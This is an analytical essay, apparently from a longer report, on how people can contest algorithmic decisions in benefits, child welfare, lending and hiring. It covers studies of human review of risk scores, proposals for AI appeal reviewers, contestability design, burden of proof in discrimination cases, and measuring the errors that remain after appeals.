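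The same reviewer can reduce errors in one of these jobs and add to them in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong decisions she sees, but also 10% of the right ones. If she signs off every decision, she corrects 40 errors and creates 95, so the total rises from 50 to 105. If she sees only the decisions that people challenge, say 30 wrong ones and 30 right ones, she corrects 24 errors and creates 3, and the total falls to 29. Let w be the share of wrong decisions among those she sees, s the share of these that she reverses, and t the share of right decisions that she reverses. Review reduces errors only if

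w × s > (1 − w) × t.

Most of the research concerns decisions that people make with algorithmic assistance. It provides some evidence about human sign-off but little about reconsideration, which a right to contest depends on.

### Experiments with risk scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, trained a model on American court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would miss a court date or be arrested again. They then asked 554 people recruited online to estimate this risk for 25 past defendants each. At a 50% risk threshold, the false positive rate was 17.7% among participants who did not see the model's estimates and 14.8% among those who did. The model's own rate was 10.1%, so seeing its estimates lowered the false positive rate by less than half as much as copying them would have.

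Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were also unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did.

Human review widened the racial gap. On average, participants' estimates were 2.4 percentage points above the model's for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. This was partly because participants raised their estimates for defendants with prior convictions, which the model had already taken into account, and Black defendants in the data had more prior convictions.

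Better presentation helped only a little. In a larger experiment, described in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants. They tried adding explanations, giving feedback after each case, and having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's. Making an estimate first produced the most accurate predictions. But no format led people to rely on the model more when it was more accurate, and racial bias persisted in the predictions about defendants (the loan data did not include race). A score can also change what people are trying to achieve. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen worried that officials who see a risk estimate may try harder to reduce risk at the expense of other aims,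 such as a defendant's liberty.

Green reviewed the wider evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people cannot provide the protection these policies promise. He also argued that the policies do harm by making officials too comfortable adopting flawed systems and by reducing the pressure on vendors and policymakers to answer for them.

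A 2025 hiring experiment supports him. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of every race equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, so human sign-off would have removed very little of the bias.

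These experiments used laypeople, and Green and Chen's participants saw the same five facts about each defendant as the model, plus race and gender. The experiments therefore tested whether people can improve on a statistical prediction using the same data, a task at which they would be expected to do worst. An official who can read a file or telephone a school has a better chance of improving on the prediction.

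### Staff who know more than the model

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model since 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model uses county records to score each child from 1 to 20. Staff see the highest score in the family, along with the allegation and the records, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more.

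| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the model | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| Model alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
| Staff with the model | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis with updated county data, and the main findings held.

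Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 staff members, many of whom thought the model gave too high a score to families with a long history of contact with public services. In one case the score was 20, the maximum, but the child was already in custody, so a caseworker saw no point in investigating the home. In another the score was low, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine for the second time.

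These examples of correction are convincing, but the smaller gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The published figures imply that staff declined to investigate 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children whom the model would have selected. They investigated 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children whom it would have passed over. Given the same recommendation, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child, perhaps because Black children had higher scores on either side of the threshold. The gap halved because staff often disagreed with the model in both directions, which brings the two groups' investigation rates closer together even if the disagreement is random. If staff had reversed a third of the model's selections and two-fifths of its omissions at random, the gap would have fallen to about 5 points without any systematic correction.

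Cheng and colleagues found that the model was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained on, such as whether a child would later enter foster care. But staff were also judging whether a child was in danger now, so the finding doesn't show which was right more often.

A county deciding whether to adopt a model needs to compare staff decisions with and without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) made that comparison with Allegheny's data from 2010 to 2020. Before the model was introduced, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and 6 points more likely among reports the model would have scored the same. Introducing the model reduced the 11-point gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the racial gap in removals from home within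 three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. False positives and false negatives, judged by later removals, fell for both races.

Two of the three authors helped develop the model, and other changes over the decade could have affected the comparison. But the result for removals held when the authors used a control group of reports that state law requires the county to investigate regardless of their score.

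The improvement came mostly from the highest-scoring reports, for which investigation is the default and a supervisor must give reasons for declining it. Although this is close to a sign-off, supervisors still declined to investigate 21% of the children concerned in the period that Cheng and colleagues studied.

For part of the first year and a half, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike the participants in the online experiments, they could compare the score with the family's records. Staff may become less able to notice wrong scores over time, however. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), staff with less experience followed the score more closely than senior colleagues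 who had made these decisions before the model existed.

Grimon and Mills found similar benefits in another setting. Their field experiment, *Better Together* (2025), randomised whether child-protection staff could see a score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, and children's hospital admissions for injuries fell by 29%. The finding on racial disparities is less certain because only about 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black.

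In child protection, combining staff judgment with a score narrowed the racial gap, whereas people in the laboratory widened it. The difference in information could plausibly explain this, but the staff were also trained, worked in teams and knew that a mistake could harm a real child.

### The case for a better machine

The legal scholar Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people should not have a general right to a human decision. In prediction tasks with plenty of past data, machines usually make fewer errors than people, and human overrides tend to add more errors than they remove. Huq cites studies in which probation officers' adjustments made risk assessments less accurate. He also cites federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court made the mandatory sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies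 found larger racial disparities.

Huq also rejects a narrower right to human review after an adverse decision. People with bad cases will appeal as well as people with good ones, and reviewers cannot reliably tell them apart. Every mistaken reversal does harm, such as giving a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it. Wealth, knowledge and social class probably predict who appeals, so the corrections will be unevenly distributed. If the model lacks an important fact, Huq would rather add it to the model for everyone than let reviewers compensate case by case, which might delay fixing the model.

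Instead, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". An institution would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the usual professional standards, and comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality. He does not use "calibrated" in its statistical sense. Audits of the whole system would do most of what others expect individual appeals to do.

This is a strong argument against having people sign off accurate predictions, and the worry about who appeals fits the evidence on filing rates. The argument is weaker against reconsideration, because the studies Huq cites mostly concern officials who adjusted a prediction on their own initiative, and those cases are a different mix from the ones reconsideration would involve. Machines also do not always predict better than people. In 2025 Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published an analysis of a randomised trial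 in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate.

The best answer to Huq is that some errors depend on facts the model never had. Huq's main example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check mixed her up with someone else. One conscientious official discovered the mistake. Huq replies that we should ask whether the system was flawed, not whether it got her case wrong. But an agency can audit its system and also correct Taylor's file, and she needs the correction to get housing assistance.

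Adding the missing fact to the model works if the fact is common and easy to record. It won't work for facts such as a child already being in custody, or a patient having a blood disorder that makes the usual reasoning about diet irrelevant. Each such fact is too rare for a model to learn much from, but there are many of them, and the affected person often knows the one that matters. Someone also has to decide whether that person's evidence is true.

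Huq accepts that machine learning is unsuited to causal and moral questions, which don't call for predictions. Much of what goes wrong in fraud cases involves such questions. For example, whether a claimant meant to deceive the agency depends on what she knew and intended, and accurate predictions about similar people can't establish that.

### Do reviewers listen to a challenge?

There is little evidence about reconsideration itself. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence offices about software such as facial recognition and programs that interpret DNA samples. The interviewees described judges and jurors who accepted the software's results uncritically, and they struggled to find experts who could explain the flaws. Several were frustrated that when a judge allowed them to examine a program closely, the prosecution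 or the company withdrew the evidence. Withdrawal may help that defendant, but it leaves the software untested for later cases. These accounts come from one side in criminal trials, and a benefits reviewer might behave differently.

Appeal statistics show that reviewers don't always defer to the original decision. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about four-fifths of the denials that people appeal. But these figures don't show how many correct decisions reviewers reverse, or how many wrong ones they uphold. Researchers could test this directly by giving reviewers challenged decisions whose correct answers are already known, and showing the original score to only half of the reviewers. If the files came from several groups, the same test would show whether reviewers believe people from some groups more readily than others.

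### Procedures that feel fair

More research exists on how people feel about contesting a decision. In 2023 Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people and varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system, and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. Human oversight had no detectable effect. If people value the chance to object more than human oversight, having an official sign off on decisions is a poor substitute for an appeal, even for winning trust.

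Appeals don't always win users' trust. In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several types of appeal against a social media platform's moderation decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made users see the decision as fairer or feel more in control. Many users wanted to dispute the rules or the use of automation, but a form about one post gave them no way to do so.

Actual appeals can be worse than the ones researchers design. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 platform users by Sarah Myers West, in which many of the 230 who had appealed reported difficulties, such as a lack of instructions or no reply. Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics. In most of them, the writers expected challenges to automated decisions to follow the same processes as challenges to human ones. Companies and academics wrote most of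 the submissions, so the analysis is weak evidence of what affected people want.

Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to accuracy. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people judge the same assessment more favourably when they think a person made it. An institution could therefore improve its ratings by putting an official's name on its decision letters, even if its decisions became no more accurate.

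Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that public acceptance matters separately from accuracy, and that it depends on reasons people can follow and a credible review of the decision. He also warns that court-like procedures do not by themselves give a private company rightful authority. His account of why people accept decisions is reasonable, but acceptance can conceal errors. An agency could invite every claimant to tell her story, reply politely within a week and never change a decision. Every error would remain, and if the polite reply persuaded claimants not to go to court, they would be worse off than with no internal appeal.

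### Could an AI system hear the appeal?

An AI reviewer would be cheap and fast, could apply the same standard at any time of the week, and could read an appeal in any major language. Huq suggests that some people, such as welfare claimants, might find it less humiliating to deal with a machine than to have a stranger judge them.

In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, as an appeal judge. They gave it a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and was not influenced by whether the defendant was sympathetic, while the judges did the opposite. A reviewer like the model would often be an improvement for benefits with fixed rules, but a bad choice where the law calls for discretion. Much stronger models now exist and might behave differently.

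A more serious problem is that a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If a reviewing model repeated 60% of the original system's errors when it read the same file, it could reverse at most 40% of the wrong decisions, even if everyone appealed, unless they supplied new evidence. A human reviewer can make the same mistakes as a model, but she can also phone an employer. An institution that wants an AI reviewer to match her would have to let it make similar enquiries.

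In a 2022 study of review procedures, Lyons and three co-authors found that participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Laws differ on whether a human must be involved. Large platforms in the EU may not decide complaints by automated means alone, whereas Brazil allows automated review of automated decisions.

A sensible compromise would let an AI system grant appeals but allow only a person to refuse them. Clear mistakes would then be corrected quickly, and staff would have more time for disputed facts. The institution would have to check a sample of the granted appeals, because people rarely complain about mistakes in their favor.

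An AI reviewer's greatest advantage may be that it doesn't have to wait for an appeal. An agency could have it recheck every adverse decision for wrong data and misapplied rules, which would help people who never appeal. In the earlier example, the system wrongly refused 100 people in group A and 150 in group B, and appeals left 60 and 126 errors. If an automatic recheck first corrected 30% of the errors in each group, and people appealed the rest at the same rates as before, 42 and 88 would remain. The gap would shrink from 66 people to 46, but group B would still have 2.1 times as many errors as group A, because its members would still be less likely to appeal and supply facts missing from their files.

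## How could contesting be made to work, and to work equally?

A law can create a right to contest in one sentence or spell out every step, and the choice affects who can use the right. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the audits and other system-wide checks that most US proposals favoured at the time. They classified such rights along two axes. The first is whether the law fixes details such as deadlines and forms in advance (a contestation rule) or establishes that people may contest and leaves the details to others (a contestation standard). The second is whether the right provides only a procedure or defines the grounds on which a challenge should succeed. The table gives an approximate example of each combination.

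| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Complaints to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act | Credit card disputes under the US Fair Credit Billing Act |
| Standard | Article 22 of the GDPR | The EU's "right to be forgotten" by search engines |

The Fair Credit Billing Act lists what counts as a billing error. Cardholders have 60 days to object in writing, the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and it cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. People without lawyers can follow a specific rule like this. A less specific standard favours those who can argue about what it requires, as Colorado's "commercially reasonable" standard probably will. But a rigid deadline shuts out people who learn of a decision late, as nearly happened to Teddy Broe in Michigan.

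The ban on collecting disputed money may help poorer cardholders most, since they can least afford to pay a charge while they dispute it. In her comment for Contestability on Colorado's draft rules, Thornhill asks for similar protection from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

### Designing for challenges

A good procedure can still fail if the agency cannot reconstruct what its system did. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend that a system be able to reproduce any contested decision, giving the same output for the same inputs. To do this, the agency has to keep the old version of the model, its parameters and a record of the data. Suppose an agency rejects a woman's application in March, retrains its model, and finds in June that the new model would approve her. Without the March version, nobody can tell whether the result changed because of her data or because of the model.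 Reproducing a decision doesn't show that it was right, but it gives both sides the same evidence to argue from.

Landau and colleagues also want agencies to stress-test the means of contesting before launch, using real cases in the communities where the system will operate. People in the pilot should not be worse off than under the old system. The recommendations include no passing standard, but an agency could work one out by giving 200 volunteers from each group it wants to compare a decision letter with a known mistake, then counting how many spot it and file a valid challenge. If 60% of fluent English speakers succeed and 25% of less fluent speakers do, the agency knows its letters will produce unequal filing rates and can rewrite them before anyone loses a benefit. Volunteers probably read more carefully than people in a crisis, so the true rates would be lower.

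Landau and colleagues want agencies to monitor the number of challenges after a system launches. This number is useful for spotting problems, but it is a poor measure of success because a low number can mean either that the system is accurate or that people can't understand the appeal form.

If a system is not contestable enough, Landau and colleagues want the agency to have an "off-ramp", a way to stop automating the decision. They admit that this is very hard after an agency has spent heavily on development. It is harder still if the caseworkers who used to decide have left, so the agency needs to keep some of them on the payroll. They also recommend contracts that require vendors to deliver contestability as a core feature and forbid them to obstruct challenges by claiming trade secrecy, which was the obstacle in the Houston teachers' case.

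To make access equal, Landau and colleagues ask for procedures that people of different cultures, languages, education levels and incomes can use. Agencies would simplify their forms. They would also involve disabled people, people with little English, and appeals lawyers, who see the same faults repeatedly, from the first discussions of a system. These proposals are sensible, but they are voluntary, and nobody has measured how much they raise filing rates. Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

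### Checking a decision against a specification

A person who is given only an explanation must still work out whether the decision broke a rule. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the institution write down in advance the rules its system must obey, in a form that a computer can check. When someone contests a decision, the computer checks it against those rules.

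Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The German competition authority investigated and cleared the airline, but rejected its initial defence that the algorithm had acted autonomously. To prepare for such complaints, an airline's lawyers and programmers would list the laws that apply and turn each into a concrete norm. For example, cheaper seats might have to sell out before more expensive ones go on sale, or prices in each tier might have to stay within 30% of their average on the same route and day over the previous five years. Programmers would express these norms in a formal language, and staff, customers and ideally the regulator would discuss whether they reflect the law accurately. When a customer contests a fare, the airline would check the recorded inputs and events against the norms, using the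 version of the algorithm that set the fare.

A norm requiring evidence of income for each fortnight would have worked very well against Robodebt, because every debt based on averaging would have failed it. But the department that ran Robodebt would also have written the norms, and it could have written its misreading of the law into them, which is why the regulator's involvement is so important.

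The method also can't help a reliable borrower whose risk the model overestimates, because no rule forbids an unintentional misprediction. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect it to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour. They suggest that, with a regulator's approval, passing the check would be enough to dismiss a complaint. That goes too far, because although failing the check should be enough to reverse a decision, passing it shouldn't be enough to uphold one. Landau and colleagues argue that if the law grants medically necessary treatment, a patient must be able to present evidence of necessity that the program never considered.

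Aler Tubella and colleagues would generally check only contested decisions, to save money. For benefits, it would be better to check every decision. Checking a handful of norms takes little computation, and it would then protect people who never file a challenge.

### Recomputing a decision from its reasons

People often contest a single step in the reasoning behind a decision. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) imagine a lender that accepts only people who are continuously employed, meaning that they have a job and have taken no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave could contest the refusal, the step that classed her as not continuously employed because of her leave, or the lender's general policy. To contest the classification, she has to know that the lender made it, and a list of the facts that counted against her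 may not reveal it.

For the challenge to have any effect, the system also needs a way to accept her grounds as input and revise its decision. Leofante and colleagues think computational argumentation can provide one. It represents a decision as a network of arguments that support or attack one another. In one common scheme, each argument starts with a score between 0 and 1, and an attack multiplies that score by one minus the attacker's strength.

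Suppose "lend to her" starts with a strength of 0.6, "she has a career break" attacks it with a strength of 0.5, and the lender requires at least 0.5 to approve. The attack lowers the case for lending to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30, so the lender refuses. The applicant replies that her employer asked her to take the break for training. If this reply has a strength of 0.8, it lowers the strength of the career-break argument to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10. The case for lending then rises to 0.6 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.54, and the lender approves.

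The outcome now depends on the 0.8 assigned to her reply. Somebody has to decide how far to believe her, and the reply fails at any strength below two-thirds. The method makes that judgement visible but doesn't make it fairer. The arguments must also produce the decision. If they only explain a neural network's output afterwards, defeating one of them leaves that output unchanged.

One person's challenge could also correct decisions about people who never complained. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model and general argument networks to recommend cancer treatments. The researchers took one patient for whom the recommendations were poor, adjusted the scores in the general network for one radiotherapy option, and clarified the definitions of two facts relevant to surgery. The recommendations for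 that patient became fully correct, and performance across all patients improved substantially. But this was a single case, and the researchers deliberately started from a version with moderate performance, which left room for improvement. They also knew the right answer, while a patient or claimant would find the right adjustment much harder to identify.

### Reviewing decisions that nobody contests

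Better design makes appeals more effective, but people still have to file them. An institution can instead select doubtful decisions and review them without a request. If this corrects a share h of the wrong decisions before anyone appeals, the remaining error rate becomes

e × (1 − h) × (1 − a × s).

In the running example of two groups, appeals left 60 errors in group A and 126 in group B. An automatic review that corrected about 52% of those 126 errors would reduce them to 60 without more appeals. The review would take reviewers' time, and the main objection, as with sign-offs, is that it adds errors if too few of the selected cases are wrong.

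One way to select cases for automatic review is to look for predictions on which equally accurate models disagree. Cen and Raghavan list four reasons why a model fails particular people: the training data contain too few people like them, the model is too simple, circumstances have changed since training, or the model lacks a relevant fact. Disagreement between models is a reasonable sign of too little data but a poor sign of a missing fact. If admissions models see only grades and degree subjects, they may all confidently reject an applicant whose work experience makes up for the wrong degree. She has to tell someone about that experience, so automatic review cannot replace appeals.

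An audit can also test whether group membership changed the outcome. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that changes a candidate's protected characteristics, and close substitutes for them, to the values of the favoured group, then scores her again with the same qualifications. If a rejection becomes an acceptance, the audit flags the candidate for human review. In a test on census income data, used in place of hiring records, reviewing 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when decisions were selected by group membership alone.

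That uses reviewers efficiently, but a candidate counts as "harmed" here if the outcome flips in this test, which is also what the method detects. The result provides little information about qualified candidates whom the software rejects for other reasons. Barach also found that correcting the listed decisions did not bring the groups' selection rates close enough to pass the four-fifths test, because supposedly neutral qualifications still carried information about group membership.

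### Is it unequal treatment to review one group more?

If group B suffers more errors and files fewer appeals, an agency might review more of group B's refusals. Members of group A could object that the agency is giving other people an extra chance because of their race or sex. A wrongly refused person in group A does lose something if the agency reviews an identical file from group B but not hers.

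The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which decides discrimination complaints, was sympathetic to such corrections in a 2023 case about the dating app Breeze. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute held the company responsible for discrimination by its algorithm. The Institute also held that removing the disadvantage is not positive discrimination, even though doing so helps the people who suffered it. It did not examine whether Breeze could have justified the original disadvantage, so the case doesn't settle how much correction the law requires.

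American law is more restrictive. Courts apply strict scrutiny to government classifications by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few black candidates would have been promoted. An employer may do this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Reviewing a refusal is milder than discarding a result, because the reviewer applies the same standard to everyone, but using race to choose whose refusals to review would still invite a lawsuit.

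Often the agency can avoid the problem by selecting cases for review based on a trait linked to the errors. In the earlier example of 5,000 benefit cuts, the 500 families with irregular wages accounted for 150 of the 200 wrong cuts. By reviewing those families' cases first, the agency would find 75% of the mistakes in 10% of the cuts, without asking anyone's race. If irregular wages are more common in one group, the gap between groups will shrink too. The agency can likewise offer an interpreter to anyone who needs one to appeal. Selecting by group is a last resort for errors that no neutral trait can locate, but where the law allows it, it is better than leaving those errors uncorrected.

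### Reopening similar cases after one reversal

When an appeal exposes a miscoded rule, the agency could reopen every decision that used the rule. Suppose the rule caused 20 of the 100 errors in group A and 100 of the 150 in group B. If the agency corrects all 120 and appeals correct the others at each group's usual rate, 48 errors remain in group A and 42 in group B.

Reopening also makes unequal filing rates matter much less, because only one person has to win. At group B's filing and reversal rates, each wronged person has a 16% chance of getting her decision reversed. If a fault affects only 20 people in that group, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. No other proposal reduces the dependence on individual appeals with so little work, provided the agency has kept its records. The agency can correct the system, rerun the stored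 cases, and reopen those whose results change.

Similar cases are harder to identify when a learned model made the decisions, and a reversal might show only that one applicant had unusual circumstances. The larger difficulty is that if losing a case meant reopening similar ones, agencies would have even more reason to concede individual cases quietly, as the Australian department did under Robodebt. The duty to reopen should therefore also apply when the agency concedes a case, and someone outside the agency should decide whether the fault affects other cases.

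### Who has to prove what

A person who challenges a system usually knows less about it than the institution does. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) therefore argues that the operator should have to show that a contested decision was fair. EU equality law requires this in part. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. Training slides from ERA (2026), the Academy of European Law, give the example of *Danfoss*, in which workers could not tell why their pay differed because their employer's pay system was opaque. The Court of Justice held that national rules on proof could be adjusted in such cases to make equality law effective.

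Robin Pocornie used the same principle against an algorithm. In the 2020/21 academic year she was a master's student at VU Amsterdam, which held its exams online because of the pandemic and used Proctorio's software to prevent cheating. The software had to detect a student's face before showing the questions. Pocornie, who is black, said that it logged her out several times and that she had to sit with a lamp shining in her face, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). She complained to the university, which denied that her skin colour was the cause, and then to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

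In December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had done so against an algorithm. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) reproduces the Institute's reasons. Because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, she could rely on general evidence. Academic research showed that face detection works less well on darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had caused her some trouble. The university cited an outside investigation that the supplier had commissioned, but nobody else could read it. The university's own login data did not compare her adequately with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

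Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports that in October 2023 the Institute accepted that Pocornie's problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. The Institute also did not blame the university for failing to test the software for bias, because the university had been under pressure and had relied on Proctorio's assurances. But the university had waited seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed that delay to racial discrimination.

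The shifted burden was valuable even though Pocornie lost on the software, because it made the university explain what had happened to her. Until then, the university had answered her with a supplier's denial and incomplete data. The explanation did not convince the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, whose *Monthly update on human rights tech November 2023* (2023) calls the university's proof only "supposedly" statistical.

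The final ruling also doesn't clear the software in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software fails to detect 5% of light-skinned students and 15% of dark-skinned students. If both groups have equally bad webcams and connections, about a third of the dark-skinned students it misses would have been missed even if their skin were light. A university could defeat a complaint by showing that the student belonged to that third, and the software would still miss dark-skinned students three times as often as light-skinned ones. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), says only that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case".

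The finding about the delay treats a slow response to a complaint as discrimination in its own right, whether or not the original complaint was justified. An agency whose appeals take twice as long for one ethnic group could face the same charge in the Netherlands even if its software made no errors. But the Institute's decisions are not binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages, as Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) notes. Even so, an evaluation that the Dutch government sent to the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2025), found that more than three-quarters of the Institute's findings of discrimination led to measures.

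Pocornie could cite published research because many scientists have tested face detection. Someone accused by an agency's private fraud model has no such research to cite. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) suggests that monitoring a system while it runs could supply the initial evidence. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) draws on 168 legal cases to argue for rights to evidence as well as explanations. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 still cannot verify it, try out alternatives or produce evidence against it.

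Shifting the burden on appeal raises the reversal rate in the formula. If that rate rose from 80% to 90% for both groups in the running example, 55 errors would remain in group A and 123 in group B. Most of group B's errors would remain because nobody had filed an appeal. Shifting the burden makes far more difference at the first decision. In the earlier example of an agency that treats silence as guilt, 2.8% of honest people in group A and 6.4% in group B received wrong adverse decisions. If the agency had to investigate instead of penalising silence, and its investigations cleared every honest person who hadn't replied, the rates would fall to 0.8% and 0.4%.

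This would take investigators' time, and one objection is that guilty people would also learn to stay silent. That is a serious problem where only the claimant has the evidence, but not where the agency could get it from employers, as it could in Australia.

### Advocates and collective claims

Funded advocates would raise the filing rate directly. Suppose they bring group B's rate up from 20% to 50%, the same as group A's. Another 45 wrongly refused people appeal and 36 of them win, leaving 90 errors uncorrected. If group B also includes 1,000 people who were rightly refused, and the share of them seeking help rises by the same amount, the advocates will see another 300 clients. At $200 a client, the programme costs $69,000, or about $1,900 for each additional reversal. That is good value if a reversal restores a year of benefits, but not if it restores a small one-off payment.

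An adviser who explains to someone why her appeal would fail also saves the tribunal a hearing, which is a reply to opponents who will point to the 300 hopeless cases. The more serious weakness, which AI drafting tools share, is that people who never understood the decision don't look for help. An agency could give an independent advice service the names of everyone it refuses, unless they object, and the service could phone them. Some people would dislike having a stranger know about their refusal, so opting out should be easy.

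Collective claims avoid the need for thousands of separate appeals. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that the success of any AI liability rules will depend heavily on how people can enforce them, especially through class actions. Barach notes that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a court has provisionally allowed a nationwide age discrimination claim over job-screening software to proceed collectively. In American age discrimination cases, people have to opt in, so participation is still unequal. An ordinary class action for damages includes everyone affected unless they opt out.

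Many American companies prevent both kinds of claim with contract clauses that require each customer or worker to go to arbitration alone. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Collective claims are also slow and expensive, and compensation years later does little for someone who needed the money at the time.

### Fair recourse

Some computer scientists have tried to equalise recourse, the ability to get a better decision next time. In 2019 Vivek Gupta and colleagues proposed measuring how far the refused people in each group are, on average, from the model's threshold for approval. If refused applicants in one group typically need $2,000 more income and those in another need $5,000, the groups have unequal recourse even if the model's error rates are the same. Gupta and colleagues trained models to reduce that difference as well as prediction errors.

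Julius von Kügelgen and co-authors objected in 2022 that distance ignores how people's circumstances affect one another. A pay rise may also increase someone's savings, and such knock-on effects may be larger for one group than for another. They therefore compared how hard it would be for people to take the necessary actions. For an individual, the test is whether recourse would have been equally hard if she had belonged to the other group, allowing for everything else about her that would then have been different. They showed that a model can satisfy a similar test for its predictions and still fail this one. The test is more sensible than distance, but it requires reliable knowledge of what causes what in people's lives, which lenders rarely have.

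Neither measure affects the filing rate or the reversal rate, so the remaining error rate for past decisions stays the same. The lender may also have to accept less accurate predictions. The main objection is that both measures count everyone the model refuses, including people it should have approved. A wrongly refused borrower who saves for a year to meet a threshold has spent that year qualifying for a loan she was already entitled to. An adapted version could count only wrongly refused people and measure the hours and money each group needs to get a refusal reversed.

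### Measuring the errors that remain

Institutions could also publish each group's error rate after appeals. Publication would not itself correct any errors, but without it nobody could tell whether the other measures had worked. The agency would have independent auditors re-examine a random sample of the refusals that stand after appeals. In a large programme with the same proportions as the running example, about 6% of those refusals would be wrong in group A and 11% in group B. A sample of 400 from each group would be enough to detect the difference. Each group's remaining error rate is its estimated number of wrong refusals divided by the number of its members entitled to the benefit.

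The audit requires 800 re-examinations however many claims the agency handles, so it adds little to a national programme's workload but a lot to a small town's. An agency might also try to improve its figures by defining errors narrowly, so the auditors should be independent.

The audit requires group data only for the people in the sample. This addresses the most common objection, that the agency doesn't know which group people belong to. Auditors could ask the sampled people directly, or a national statistics office could match their cases to its own records and return only totals. Where the law permits it, matching is more reliable, because people who distrust the agency may refuse to answer.

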